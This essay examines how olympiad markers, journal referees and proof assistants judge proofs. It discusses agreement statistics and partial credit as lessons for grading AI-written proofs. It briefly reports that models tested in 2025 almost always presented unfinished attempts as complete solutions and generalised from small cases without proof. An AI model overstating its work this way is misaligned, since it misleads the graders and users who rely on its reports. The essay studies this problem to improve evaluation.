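# What olympiad marking, peer review and proof assistants teach about grading AI reasoning

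## What does a grader of an argument have to decide?

A grader of an argument has to decide whether the reasons given are good enough to support the conclusion. In mathematics the argument is a proof, a chain of steps from accepted facts to the statement in question. Mathematicians have long judged proofs in two ways. At olympiads, school students write full solutions to hard problems and markers score them. In peer review, a journal sends a submitted paper to an expert before deciding whether to publish it. More recently, mathematicians have also used proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

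Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write long proofs too, and a person or program has to grade them. Researchers have mostly measured the models' mathematical ability by comparing their final answers with an answer key. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that many proof problems have no final answer to compare. When there is one, a solution can reach it through invalid steps.

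### A right answer with a broken argument

Take this problem: find every prime number p for which p² + 2 is also prime. A solver writes:

> For p = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 we get 6, 11, 27, 51 and 123. Only 11 is prime. The same happens for all larger primes, so the answer is p = 3.

The answer is correct, and a grader with only an answer key would pass it. But the last sentence is unsupported, because checking five cases proves nothing about the infinitely many that remain. A proof can cover them all at once. Every prime other than 3 is one more or one less than a multiple of 3, so its square is one more than a multiple of 3. Adding 2 to the square gives a multiple of 3 that is bigger than 3, which cannot be prime.

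Language models have made this mistake. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), former olympiad competitors marked model solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They often found that models had taken a pattern from small cases and asserted it for all cases without proof. This habit does little harm when a problem asks only for a number, so tests that check only the number miss it.

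### Verdict, fault, seriousness, credit

It is easy to reach the verdict that the prime-number solution does not establish that 3 is the only such prime. Finding the fault is a separate job, which a grader can skip and still get the verdict right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models did very well when they simply had to guess whether a proof was correct, and significantly worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. A lucky verdict does not help an author repair the proof, and it is weak evidence that the grader followed the argument.

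Graders usually look for the earliest bad step, since everything after it may depend on it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs its model grader to find that step even when the final answer is right. Petrov and colleagues' markers also recorded the first wrong or poorly explained step in each solution, and classed it as faulty logic, an unproven or false assumption, a strategy that was wrong from the start, or a slip in algebra or arithmetic. The sentence about "all larger primes" is an unjustified leap, so it would count as faulty logic.

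The seriousness of a fault depends on how much of the argument relies on the faulty step and how easily the author could fix it. Suppose another solver gives the full multiple-of-3 argument but forgets to mention that p = 3 works, an omission that one line would fix. Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains*, reprints several marking schemes, the rules for how many points each step, omission or error is worth. One scheme deducts one point out of seven for this kind of omission. Another deducts one point for a minor error that the solver could easily correct and two for a more significant one that is still easy to fix. These small deductions don't suit the broken solution, because it lacks the only idea the problem requires.

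A grader must also decide how much credit unfinished work deserves. In Chen's sample schemes, a correct answer alone earns zero points, and in one of them, so does settling special cases. By those standards the first solver has probably earned nothing. Nor can a grader infer the credit for a step from the deduction for omitting it. Chen gives the example of the base case of an induction, the easy starting case of a common type of proof. An otherwise complete solution may lose a point for leaving it out, but a solution containing only the base case need not earn one.

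### Markers, referees and proof assistants

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest to which each country sends up to six school students. One of its aims, according to the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), is to discover and encourage mathematical talent. The marking suits that aim because every solution gets a whole number of points out of seven, so good unfinished work can earn points. The leaders of the student's team and the official markers, called coordinators, read the solution independently. Chen, who has been a coordinator and blogs as vEnhance, writes in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the leaders' job is to make the best honest case for their students, while the coordinators keep the marks uniform.

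All this assumes a particular kind of author. IMO contestants work alone, for four and a half hours a day, without books or electronic devices, and one of them takes an oath of honest conduct on behalf of everyone. A coordinator who suspects an irregularity refers it upwards instead of adjusting the mark. Petrov and colleagues observe that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models they tested in 2025 almost always presented their attempts as solutions. A marker can therefore take some guidance from the confidence of a student's writing, but could take almost none from the confidence of those models' writing.

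A referee is an expert who reports on a submitted paper to a journal editor, who makes the decision. The referee has to judge whether the result matters as well as whether the proof is right. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with editors of mathematics journals, who agreed that the author is mainly responsible for correctness. One editor put the author's share at 100% and the referee's at 85%. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, the referee need only be "reasonably convinced". Referees look for the places where the proof could plausibly fail and seldom check it line by line. The system assumes that authors have a reputation to protect. Referees usually know who wrote the proof, and may check it less closely if the author has a good record in the area than if the author is a recent PhD.

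Proof assistants check the steps of a proof so that human readers don't have to. In the proof assistant Lean, a core program called the kernel checks the whole formal proof, and a proof with a gap earns no partial credit. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the work of malicious authors, which calls for stricter checks.

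The manual also separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement is faithful to the intended theorem. If someone typed the prime-number problem into Lean with the condition "p is less than 12", the first solver's five calculations would become a complete and valid proof of that statement, but not of the original problem.

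### Agreement is not correctness

Reliability is how closely graders agree with each other. Validity is how well their marks measure what they are meant to measure, which here is whether the argument is correct and complete. If two graders read only the last line of each solution to the prime-number problem, they would agree every time, so their marking would be perfectly reliable. But it would have little validity, because both would give full marks to the broken solution.

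Measuring reliability requires two independent marks for the same piece of work. Olympiads produce these routinely, but mathematics journals mostly ask for a single report, according to the editors in Greiffenhagen's study, so there is often no second report to compare. Validity is harder to measure, because someone has to know independently of the grading whether the work is correct. Ospanov and colleagues took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and planted errors that matched particular deductions in the marking scheme, so they knew where the faults were before anyone graded. However, planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own.

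In most studies, the "accepted" mark is the one human experts gave, perhaps after discussion. Experts make mistakes, so agreement with them is evidence, but not proof, that a grader's marks are valid.

### Putting numbers on agreement

Suppose five proofs have the accepted marks below, and a new grader marks them as well.

| Proof | Accepted mark | Grader's mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
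| B | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| E | 7 | 5 | −2 |

Exact agreement is the share of proofs with identical marks, here three out of five, or 60%. The average error (mean absolute error) is the average size of the differences, ignoring their signs, which is 4/5 = 0.8 points. Bias is the average difference with the signs kept, so +2 and −2 cancel and the bias is zero, although the grader was too generous to one author and too harsh to another.

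Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line. Write *a* for the distance of each accepted mark above or below the average accepted mark, and *b* for the distance of the grader's mark above or below the grader's own average. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \cdot \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

and comes to about 0.93 for the table. Correlation takes no notice of a constant shift. A grader who added two points to every mark would score a perfect 1.

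Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does penalise such a shift. It descends from a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to allow for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, and it adds a penalty that grows with the square of the disagreement:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k}(x_k-y_k)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}(x_k-y_l)^2}$$

There are *n* proofs, and proof *k* has accepted mark *x*ₖ and grader's mark *y*ₖ. The top of the fraction adds up the squared differences between the two marks for each proof. The bottom compares every accepted mark with every one of the grader's marks, which gives the total to expect on average if someone shuffled the grader's marks at random among the proofs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random shuffling would be expected to produce.

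For the table, the squared differences add up to 4 + 4 = 8. After random shuffling, they would add up to 81.6 on average. QWK is therefore 1 − 8/81.6, or about 0.90. That sounds excellent, even though the grader misgraded two of the five proofs by two points each.

Real experts show the same pattern. Two annotators marked Ospanov and colleagues' 48 doctored solutions, and their marks had a correlation of 0.89 and a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76. They gave the same mark only 58% of the time, but were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

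QWK also depends heavily on which marks are in the sample. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena give an example in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*. If one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 1 and 3, QWK is 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead, QWK rises to 0.78, even though their disagreements are the same. This happens because QWK compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected if their marks were shuffled at random, which grows as the marks spread out. Olympiad marks bunch at the two ends of the scale, which raises their QWK.

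When the marks in a sample have almost no spread, QWK can be low even if the grader is nearly always right. If twenty worthless proofs all have an accepted mark of 0, and a grader gives nineteen of them 0 and one of them 1, exact agreement is 95% but QWK is zero. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, found unstable or misleading QWK values when marks were lopsided and when they varied the dataset size and score range.

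This matters because people use QWK to decide whether a grader is good enough. Doewes and colleagues cite a common rule in essay scoring that an automated grader needs a QWK of at least 0.70 against human marks. If the accepted marks are 0, 0, 2, 5 and 5, and a grader gives 2, 2, 4, 7 and 7, every mark is wrong, but the correlation is 1 and QWK is 0.72, which meets the rule. The bias of +2 makes the error obvious, so it makes sense to report bias and exact agreement next to any coefficient, and better still to show the full table of accepted marks against given ones.

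### False passes and false fails

None of these coefficients separates false passes from false fails, the two mistakes that matter most when someone has to act on the result. A grader makes a false pass by accepting a wrong or incomplete argument, and a false fail by rejecting a correct one. Counting these mistakes requires a passing score, and the count can change with the score chosen. In the table, proof E is a false fail if only a 7 passes, but if 5 is enough, the grader made no pass-or-fail mistakes.

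A single false pass barely lowers quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). If a grader marks a hundred proofs, fifty worth 0 and fifty worth 7, and its only error is to give one of the worthless proofs a 7, QWK is 0.98. That grader passes one in fifty wrong proofs. At the same error rate, on a thousand attempts at a very hard problem, of which ten are correct, it would pass about twenty wrong proofs along with the ten correct ones. Two in three of its passes would then be wrong, because correct proofs are much rarer in the second set.

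False passes do the most damage where nobody will check again. Published theorems are one example, since other mathematicians build on them. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study trusted the community to find mistakes in important papers eventually, but mistakes in papers few people read are less likely to be found. Another example is training, where a developer who rewards a model according to a grader's marks rewards a fault each time the grader misses one.

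A false fail is usually the worse error in a contest, because a student who loses a medal to a careless marker cannot sit the exam again. It is also worse in a search for a rare correct proof when a stricter check comes afterwards, because a false pass then only leads to an extra reading, while a false fail may discard the only correct proof. Proof assistants are so strict that Petrov and colleagues called formal checking "overly punitive" for mostly correct reasoning, since a small error can make an otherwise valid proof fail. That strictness is worth having for a theorem that others will rely on, but a marker who takes off one point is a better judge of a student who drops a minus sign.

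## How do olympiads give partial credit?

Olympiads usually mark each problem out of 7, but markers rarely give marks in the middle of the scale. The table shows what each mark means at the USAMO and the IMO, according to Chen's *Contest Rules FAQs*. The last column shows how often each mark was given at the 2025 US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), an online contest that Chen directed, with 139 students and six problems. These counts come from Chen's *The 7th US Ersatz Math Olympiad* (2025).

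| Mark | Usual meaning | Count at USEMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Solved | 147 |
| 6 | Tiny slip that the contestant could repair | 26 |
| 5 | Small gap or mistake, away from the central idea | 23 |
| 4 | Rare | 3 |
| 3 | Rare | 2 |
| 2 | A lot of genuine progress | 28 |
| 1 | Significant progress | 102 |
| 0 | Special cases, busy work, many pages leading nowhere | 503 |

Markers call scripts in the top band "7−", and start from 7 and subtract points for mistakes. They call scripts in the bottom band "0+", and start from 0 and add points for progress. In *some musings for october*, a USEMO grader who blogs as potatostealer (2022) describes sorting scripts into these two piles before reading any of them seriously, based on whether a full solution looks likely. So the marker begins with something close to a pass-or-fail decision and sets the exact points later.

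A marker may give a 3 or a 4 when it is unclear whether the student has essentially solved the problem, or when the problem has two separate parts. At the 2021 USA Junior Mathematical Olympiad, only 28 of 1,148 marks were 3 or 4 (Bajnok and Chen, 2021, *Report on the 12th Annual USA Junior Mathematical Olympiad*). Half of those were on a single problem, which asked for the least number of moves needed to reach a certain position. That problem has two parts, because a solver must find a sequence of moves and prove that no shorter one works.

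Chen explains that graders avoid marks in the middle of the scale so that a student's total is roughly seven times the number of problems solved. If one student beats another by more than a few points, it should be because they solved more problems. At USEMO 2025 this mostly worked. No student whose marks were all below 5 totalled more than 6, which is less than the 7 points for one full solution. But one student scored 2, 0, 4, 7, 5 and 2, and the 4 and the two 2s raised the total to 20, ahead of six students on 19 who each had three marks of 5 or more.

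### Points that do not add

Many marking schemes keep the two bands apart by not simply adding the points for each part. In one common kind, which markers call "2 + 2 = 7", either half of a two-part problem earns 2 points alone, and both halves together earn 7. A student who has solved one half therefore gains 5 points by solving the other. Chen has also seen schemes of 1 + 1 = 7 and 3 + 5 = 7.

Points for small observations often aren't added together. If a scheme lists three starting observations worth 1 point each and another worth 2, an unfinished solution with all four may get 2 points instead of 5. Other schemes do add the points, but the items total less than full marks. In a geometry problem from USEMO 2020, the items are worth 1, 1, 2 and 0 points, for a total of 4, but a student who proves all of them has a complete solution and gets 7.

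A captain can likewise add up deductions or count only the largest one. Either way, deductions normally apply only to solutions that are otherwise complete, because they measure how far a paper falls short of a full solution. A student who has proved only one useful lemma is so far from finishing that a forgotten easy case makes no difference.

Many problems have several quite different solutions, and the captain writes a separate list of items for each. The marker scores the paper against every list and takes the highest score. The marker never adds points from different lists, because partial progress on two solutions doesn't amount to a complete one.

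For the second problem of USEMO 2025, the captain set a maximum of 3 points for unfinished solutions and a minimum of 5 for essentially correct ones, so nobody could get a 4.

### No points for naming a theorem

Chen advises captains to offer a point for a theorem only if the student applies it to a particular object and reaches a particular conclusion. Otherwise a student could collect points by listing theorems that sound relevant. The 2025 USEMO schemes follow this advice. On one problem, students earn 1 point for applying the inclusion-exclusion principle (a standard counting method) and explaining what happens to each term, but 0 for only stating it.

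Unfinished calculations get similar treatment. Many geometry problems can in principle be solved by turning everything into coordinates, but by IMO tradition an incomplete attempt to do so earns nothing. Chen, writing as vEnhance, defends the rule in *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024) with two imaginary students. One sees that the algebra will be too long to finish and drops the idea. The other fills five pages, gives up, and writes that simplifying gives the desired result. Partial credit would reward the second student for worse judgement, and coaches would have to train students to begin calculations they could not complete. A language model can produce theorem names and pages of algebra very easily, which makes both rules more useful for marking its proofs.

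Even a single contest can be inconsistent about giving credit for guesses. The second problem of USEMO 2025 asked students to prove that certain circles are all related to one fixed point. The marking scheme gave 1 point for correctly identifying the point without proof. Thirty-one of the 139 students got exactly 1 on this problem, and the scheme lists no other way to get that mark. Some other USEMO schemes give nothing for a correct answer alone. A student with a score of 1 may therefore have proved a lemma or only guessed correctly, depending on the problem.

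Chen notes that a correct and complete solution at the USAMO or IMO gets the full 7 points whatever its style, although a marker can't give points for something they can't follow. By contrast, the USA Mathematical Talent Search's *Round 3 Grading Rubric* for 2025–26 allows graders to take a point off a solution that is badly written or hard to follow.

### Writing a scheme and testing it

The problem captain first tries to solve the problem, then reads the official solutions and, if possible, some by students. For each approach, the captain lists the main milestones, weaker versions of them, special cases that students might try, claims they might guess without proof, and likely mistakes in otherwise complete solutions. The captain then tries the list on some randomly chosen papers and adds whatever is missing.

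Choosing the point values is harder. Chen tells captains to discuss them with the other graders, because all six schemes in a contest should be about equally generous. At the USEMO, captains draft the schemes from Monday to Wednesday after the weekend contest, then test them on real papers before declaring them ready by Friday.

The finished scheme won't cover every paper, and Chen thinks captains shouldn't try to make it do so. It should settle the score of most normal papers, and the captain should personally decide all the unusual ones so that they get the same treatment. In 2025, USEMO captains also had to sign off on every paper for their problem. The Talent Search leaves more to the individual grader, who weighs how much constructive progress an unusual solution makes and how close it is to complete. Chen's arrangement should be more consistent as long as there are few unusual papers,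 though one captain can be consistently wrong. Anyone who gives a scheme like this to an automated grader has to decide who will score the unusual papers.

### Three scripts and two ways of marking

In the second problem of USEMO (2021), contestants had to find all integers *n* ≥ 1 such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly *n* positive divisors. For example, *n* = 6 works, because 2⁶ − 1 = 63 has the six divisors 1, 3, 7, 9, 21 and 63. The full answer is 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32.

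One solution writes *n* as 2ᵏ*m*, where *m* is odd, and factorises:

$$2^n - 1 = (2^m-1)\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\left(2^{2^j m}+1\right)$$

For *n* = 12, where *k* = 2 and *m* = 3, this gives 4,095 = 7 × 9 × 65. No two of the *k* + 1 factors have a common divisor greater than 1, so multiplying their numbers of divisors gives the number of divisors of 2ⁿ − 1, which must equal *n*. Only square numbers have an odd number of divisors. If no factor were square, *n* would be divisible by 2 at least *k* + 1 times, but it is divisible by 2 only *k* times. So at least one factor is a square. A short argument shows that this can happen only if *m* is 1 or 3.

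The last step is to find which values of *k* work. If *m* = 1, then 2 + 1, 2² + 1, 2⁴ + 1 and so on must all be prime. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are prime but the sixth is not, which leaves the powers of 2 up to 32. If *m* = 3, only *n* = 6 works.

The scheme that Chen reprints gives 2 points for proving that one factor is a square, 3 for proving that *m* is 1 or 3, and 7 for a complete solution. The factorisation alone earns 0, and so does the correct list of answers. A second official solution, based on counting prime factors, has its own items worth 2 and 3 points. Each deduction is 1 point, for faults such as using the fact about squares without proof, giving a wrong list, or not saying that the numbers on the list work. An unfinished solution gets the points for the largest item it earns, and a complete one gets 7 minus its largest deduction.

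Now take three invented scripts:

- Ana carries the argument through to the end. However, she uses the fact about squares without proof, leaves 32 off her final list, and never says that the numbers on the list work.
- Ben proves that *m* is 1 or 3 and stops.
- Cara proves that one of the factors is a square and gets stuck. She starts again with the other official solution, reaches its 2-point item and gets stuck again.

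| Script | USEMO scheme | Simple addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Cara | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Simply adding the marks moves Ben ahead of Ana and brings Cara level with her. This ranking is poor because only Ana knows how to solve the problem, and she could fix her script in a few lines. Ben's 5 counts some of his work twice, because he had to prove that a factor is a square to get his result about *m*. Cara gets 4 for two starts, although neither helps her finish the other.

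A careful captain could write a better additive scheme. It would give Ben 1 extra point for his second step instead of 3, and it would not let Cara add points from two approaches. The scores would then be 4, 3 and 2. Ana would lead again, but only by one point, and one lucky observation on another problem could erase her lead.

### American, IMO and Putnam marking

Contests differ widely in how much credit they give for unfinished work. Chen counts the United States among the countries that give the least, and the IMO and the Romanian Master of Mathematics, another international contest, as more generous. The USEMO follows American practice and is stricter than the IMO about giving an incomplete solution more than 2 points.

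The IMO was once stricter too, according to vEnhance. He has noticed more and more IMO schemes that split the 7 points into parts and add them up, which usually gives students more points. One scheme from 2018 gave a point for proving that a number in a certain sequence could not be zero. Outsiders can't easily check how widespread the change is because, as far as vEnhance knows, the IMO's schemes are not public.

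The Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, uses a different scale but also gives few marks in the middle. Since 1962 it has had twelve problems worth 10 points each, according to Gallian's *The Putnam Competition from 1938-2012*. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the contest, lists 3,646 marks for the top 516 contestants in its *2023 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2025), leaving out problems with no mark. Of these, 1,997 are between 8 and 10, 1,583 are between 0 and 3, and only 66 are between 4 and 7, including three 6s and no 5s.

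The gap also appears in the total scores. In the MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026), 353 of the 4,329 participants scored exactly 10, while only 12 scored 6 or 7. A student who solves one problem and earns nothing else gets 10, and partial progress almost never earns 6 or 7 points.

### The case for generous credit

The usual argument for generous marking is that low scores discourage students, and strict marking of hard problems produces many low scores. On the 2025 Putnam, 1,712 participants (about 40%) scored zero. A student who scores zero can't tell from the score whether they came close on three problems or made no progress on any of the twelve.

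Strict marking can also make a single point matter far too much among the lowest scorers. In 2006 the Putnam ranked teams by adding up their members' individual ranks, so lower totals were better. Gallian reports that a member who scored 1 added 1,266.5 to the team's total, while a member who scored 0 added 2,501. A team's position could therefore depend on whether a marker found something small to reward in one member's work. A more generous scheme would spread out the scores of these students.

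Chen accepts that discouragement matters but worries about how generous partial credit affects the rest of the ranking. Suppose one student solves two problems and scores 14. Another also solves two, but gets 5 points on a third because that problem's captain was lenient, and finishes with 19. Chen says he has seen cases like this many times. He wants results to depend as little as possible on who wrote the marking schemes, and thinks capping unfinished work at about 2 points is an easy way to do this. He presents this as his own opinion, not as American policy.

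Chen also objects that a scheme can be exploitable, meaning that knowing it gives a contestant a reason to do anything other than try to solve the problem. This year's schemes will probably resemble last year's, so coaches can learn what tends to earn a point. A contestant who doesn't expect to solve the hardest problem might then spend the time looking for easy observations. When Chen saw the item about zero in the 2018 scheme, his first thought as a coach was that he would have to tell his students about it. He publishes the USEMO's schemes in full, but would now hesitate to publish the IMO's. To encourage weaker students, he would rather set four problems a day than three, with two of them easy.

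I'd expect this objection to grow with the stakes and with how often the same kind of test recurs.

Chen supports this argument with anecdotes rather than counts of students who changed how they worked. The argument applies mainly to contests that rank people. A teacher who wants to know how far a beginner got has good reason to give credit for small steps.

### What 2 out of 7 says about an AI system

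An AI system that gets 2 out of 7 for a proof has usually proved something the captain thought worth listing in the marking scheme, but it has not solved the problem. The mark does not mean that 29% of the proof is correct, or that the system was 29% of the way to a solution. It also doesn't show whether the system admitted to being stuck or presented the attempt as a finished proof.

An average of 2 is harder to interpret. Suppose two systems each attempt six problems. One scores 7, 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the other scores 2 on every problem. Both total 12 out of 42, but the first has essentially solved two problems and the second has solved none. If a contest caps unfinished work at 2 points, 12 is the highest total possible without solving anything, so any higher total must include a solution. Under a generous additive scheme, a higher total can be reached without one. Ben's script earned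 3 or 5 points depending on the scheme, so percentages from different contests are not comparable unless the schemes are similar.

Averaging the marks from several attempts at one problem hides a similar difference. A system that scores 7, 1, 0 and 0 averages 2, as does a system that scores 2 on all four attempts. Someone who can recognise a correct proof would get one from the first system but nothing usable from the second.

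Among human contestants, the average mark on a problem can be misleading. On the first problem of USEMO 2025, the average was 3.41, but only three of the 139 students got a 3 or a 4, while 62 got at least 5 and 74 got at most 2. The choice of statistic can also change which problem looks harder. The second problem had a higher average than the fifth (1.29 against 1.09) and more full marks (19 against 6). But slightly more students got at least 5 on the fifth (23 against 22), because its marking scheme gave 5 points for some substantial but unfinished solutions.

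## When is a gap in a proof acceptable?

A gap in a proof is a step that the author asserts without justifying it in the text, whether or not the step is true. Olympiad markers take a point or two off a solution with a small gap, yet mathematicians routinely publish proofs with gaps. *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019) quotes a strict definition by the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane: a proof is rigorous if someone has written it, or could write it, as a chain of formal inferences from the axioms of set theory. Hamami thinks this standard is too high, because the proofs mathematicians write fall well short of it.

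Almost all published proofs have gaps, so a grader cannot reject a proof just for having one. But some gaps are unacceptable, such as when a solver checks five primes and concludes that the claim holds for all of them.

### Five kinds of gap

| Kind of gap | What the author writes | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Routine and true | "*n*² is even, so *n* is even." | The square of an odd number is odd. |
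| True but hard | "Clearly, 8 and 9 are the only powers that differ by 1." | A proof that took mathematicians from 1844 to 2002 to find. (Powers here are squares, cubes and so on of positive whole numbers.) |
| True under an unstated condition | "*a* < *b*, so *a*² < *b*²." | Neither number is negative. Without that condition the step can fail: −3 is less than 1, but 9 is more than 1. |
| False | "Every number one more than a multiple of 4 has a prime factor that is also one more than a multiple of 4." | Nothing can fill this gap. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. |
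| The whole problem | "There is always a larger prime, so there are infinitely many primes." | A proof that there is always a larger prime. |

Leaving out a routine step usually helps the reader, because trivial details make the main idea harder to find. A hard step needs a proof or a citation. For example, an author who uses the fact that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive positive perfect powers can justify it by citing Preda Mihăilescu's theorem, but not by writing "clearly".

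The step from *a* < *b* to *a*² < *b*² is harmless if *a* and *b* are the lengths of two sides of a triangle. If *a* or *b* can be negative, the grader has to check whether the rest of the argument still holds without that step.

The sentence about larger primes is true, and nobody would object to it in a paper on some other subject. It fails here because it only restates what the author has to prove. So the mark for a missing step depends on what the author set out to prove and who the readers are, as well as on whether the step is true.

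### What the author knows and what the reader can supply

In *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, the philosopher Don Fallis (2003) sorts gaps by what the author has done. Suppose a proof needs the fact that *n*² + 1 is a multiple of 5 whenever *n* ends in 2 or 8. The author proves this for numbers ending in 2 and writes that the other case is similar. The gap is enthymematic if the author also worked out the other case but left it off the page, and untraversed if the author never worked it out. It is universally untraversed if no other mathematician has worked it out either. Fallis separates all of these from an inferential gap, where the steps the author has in mind do not amount to a proof.

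A reader who sees "the other case is similar" cannot tell from those words alone whether the author did the calculation, trusted that it would work, or made a mistake.

Line Edslev Andersen, another philosopher, interviewed eight mathematicians about how they referee papers. Their answers support the view that a gap is acceptable if the relevant experts can see it and still find the proof convincing. Referees limit some kinds of gap, but they may also ask an author to cut detail from the easy parts.

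Authors have to learn where experts want detail. For *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen interviewed a PhD student and his supervisor about a paper the two had written together. The student knew the subject well but had never written a research paper for mathematicians, and they spent two years revising his very detailed first draft.

Fallis's and Andersen's tests can give different results. An author may have checked a step that no reader could reconstruct, or guessed one that any expert could fill in within a minute. A grader with only the text can judge whether an expert could fill the gap, which is Andersen's test, but usually can't tell whether the author checked the step, which is Fallis's.

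A famous short proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem leaves a step to the reader. The theorem states that for any finite set of points that do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof considers every pair made up of a line through at least two of the points and a point off that line, and picks a pair with the smallest distance between them. It does not explain why a smallest distance exists, so the reader has to notice that there are only finitely many pairs. For the infinite set of all points with whole-number coordinates, there is no smallest distance and the theorem is false.

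Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked 112 mathematicians, from PhD students to senior faculty, how well various adjectives described this proof, then grouped people with similar answers. In two of the three groups, 61 people in all, the average rating for precision was low. Many mathematicians evidently see this widely admired proof as less than careful. But nobody asked them whether it was valid, so the ratings don't show that they would have rejected it.

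### Eight mathematicians and a five-line proof

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) watched eight research mathematicians think aloud as they judged arguments in number theory. He presented four arguments as the work of students in a first course on proof, and four harder ones as the kind a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. All eight mathematicians had refereed papers, but none specialised in number theory, and only two had time to judge every argument.

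All eight rejected the plainly bad arguments, which were two student arguments with broken logic and a decoy that Weber had built around the false claim in the table above. Seven accepted a correct student argument, and the eighth rejected it because its first three lines were awkward.

The argument that divided them was supposed to prove that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*. Shortened slightly, it runs:

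> Let *n*² = 3*x*. Then *n* × *n* = 3*x*. Thus 3 divides *n*.

Two of the mathematicians called this proof valid, five called it invalid and one could not decide. All eight had noticed the missing fact that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but they were unsure whether a student could use it without stating it. One reasoned that it would be "silly" to set the problem for a class that already knew this fact, so the student had skipped the whole problem. The mathematician who could not decide would have accepted the proof if Weber had written it, but wanted to know what a student had been taught.

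The missing fact is worth stating. The argument works only because 3 is prime, and the student never mentions primes. If 4 replaces 3 throughout, every line reads just as well, but the conclusion is false, since 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not. A marking scheme could have prevented most of the disagreement by listing the results students may use without proof.

Weber also recorded how the mathematicians filled gaps. They judged 225 steps and accepted 122 of them at once. They accepted another 77 after stopping to find a reason. They constructed something close to a proof of the step in only 15 of those 77 cases. In 33 they relied on an informal argument, and in 19 on examples. Twice, a mathematician accepted a general claim after checking a single example. The remaining ten explanations fitted no category.

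So competent readers often fill a gap with reasons that fall short of a proof. Weber suggests the mathematicians may have seen how to turn their reasons into proofs, or may have settled for being fairly sure, but his data can't show which. The mathematicians also spent at most twenty minutes on each argument, far less than a referee might.

### Missed errors or different standards?

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger study, in which 109 research-active mathematicians judged whether one argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. They were substantially divided. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

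The researchers then showed the people who had accepted the argument an objection from other mathematicians. Most kept their verdict. If they had overlooked a fault, many should have changed their minds once they saw it, so a difference in standards is the better explanation. Some may just have been reluctant to back down.

Mathematicians agree much more about standard proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that more than 98% agreed on three of them, accepting two textbook proofs and rejecting an argument that only checked examples, while 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted one that consisted entirely of a picture. A calculus argument with a disputed gap, like the one Inglis and colleagues used, is a harder test of agreement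 than a textbook proof.

### The same proof from a colleague and a student

*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) tested whether mathematicians judge a proof differently depending on who they think wrote it. The researchers wrote a complete and an incomplete proof of each of three propositions. The incomplete versions left out small details, such as what a newly introduced letter stood for. The researchers told nine mathematicians that a colleague had presented the incomplete proofs in a lecture. Later they showed them the same proofs, said that a student had written them, and asked for a mark out of 10.

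Most of the mathematicians accepted the proofs from a colleague and were more critical when the author was a student. One admitted reading the colleague's proof on the assumption that it would be "correct and good". Five said the gaps were not much of a problem in a colleague's proof, and one thought such a gap would be good in a textbook, because students would have to work out the step themselves.

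That last comment points to a weakness in the experiment. A lecturer may leave a gap as an exercise, while a student has to demonstrate understanding, so the researchers changed the purpose of the proof along with its author. The mathematicians also always saw the colleague's version first, and for two of the propositions they saw the student's incomplete proof next to a complete one. That comparison may have caused some of the extra strictness.

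Weber's interviews gave similar results. Six of the eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. Four said they were more inclined to think a doubtful claim was wrong if a student had made it. One said he would look deeper into a strange step from a colleague, but would "usually just assume its nonsense" if it came from a student.

Markers also consider more than what the student wrote. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), Robert Moore had four professors mark six undergraduate proofs out of 10. Davies and colleagues note that the professors often referred to how well the student seemed to understand the mathematics. Two markers can therefore agree about what is missing from a proof and still give different marks, if one thinks the student knew it and the other doesn't.

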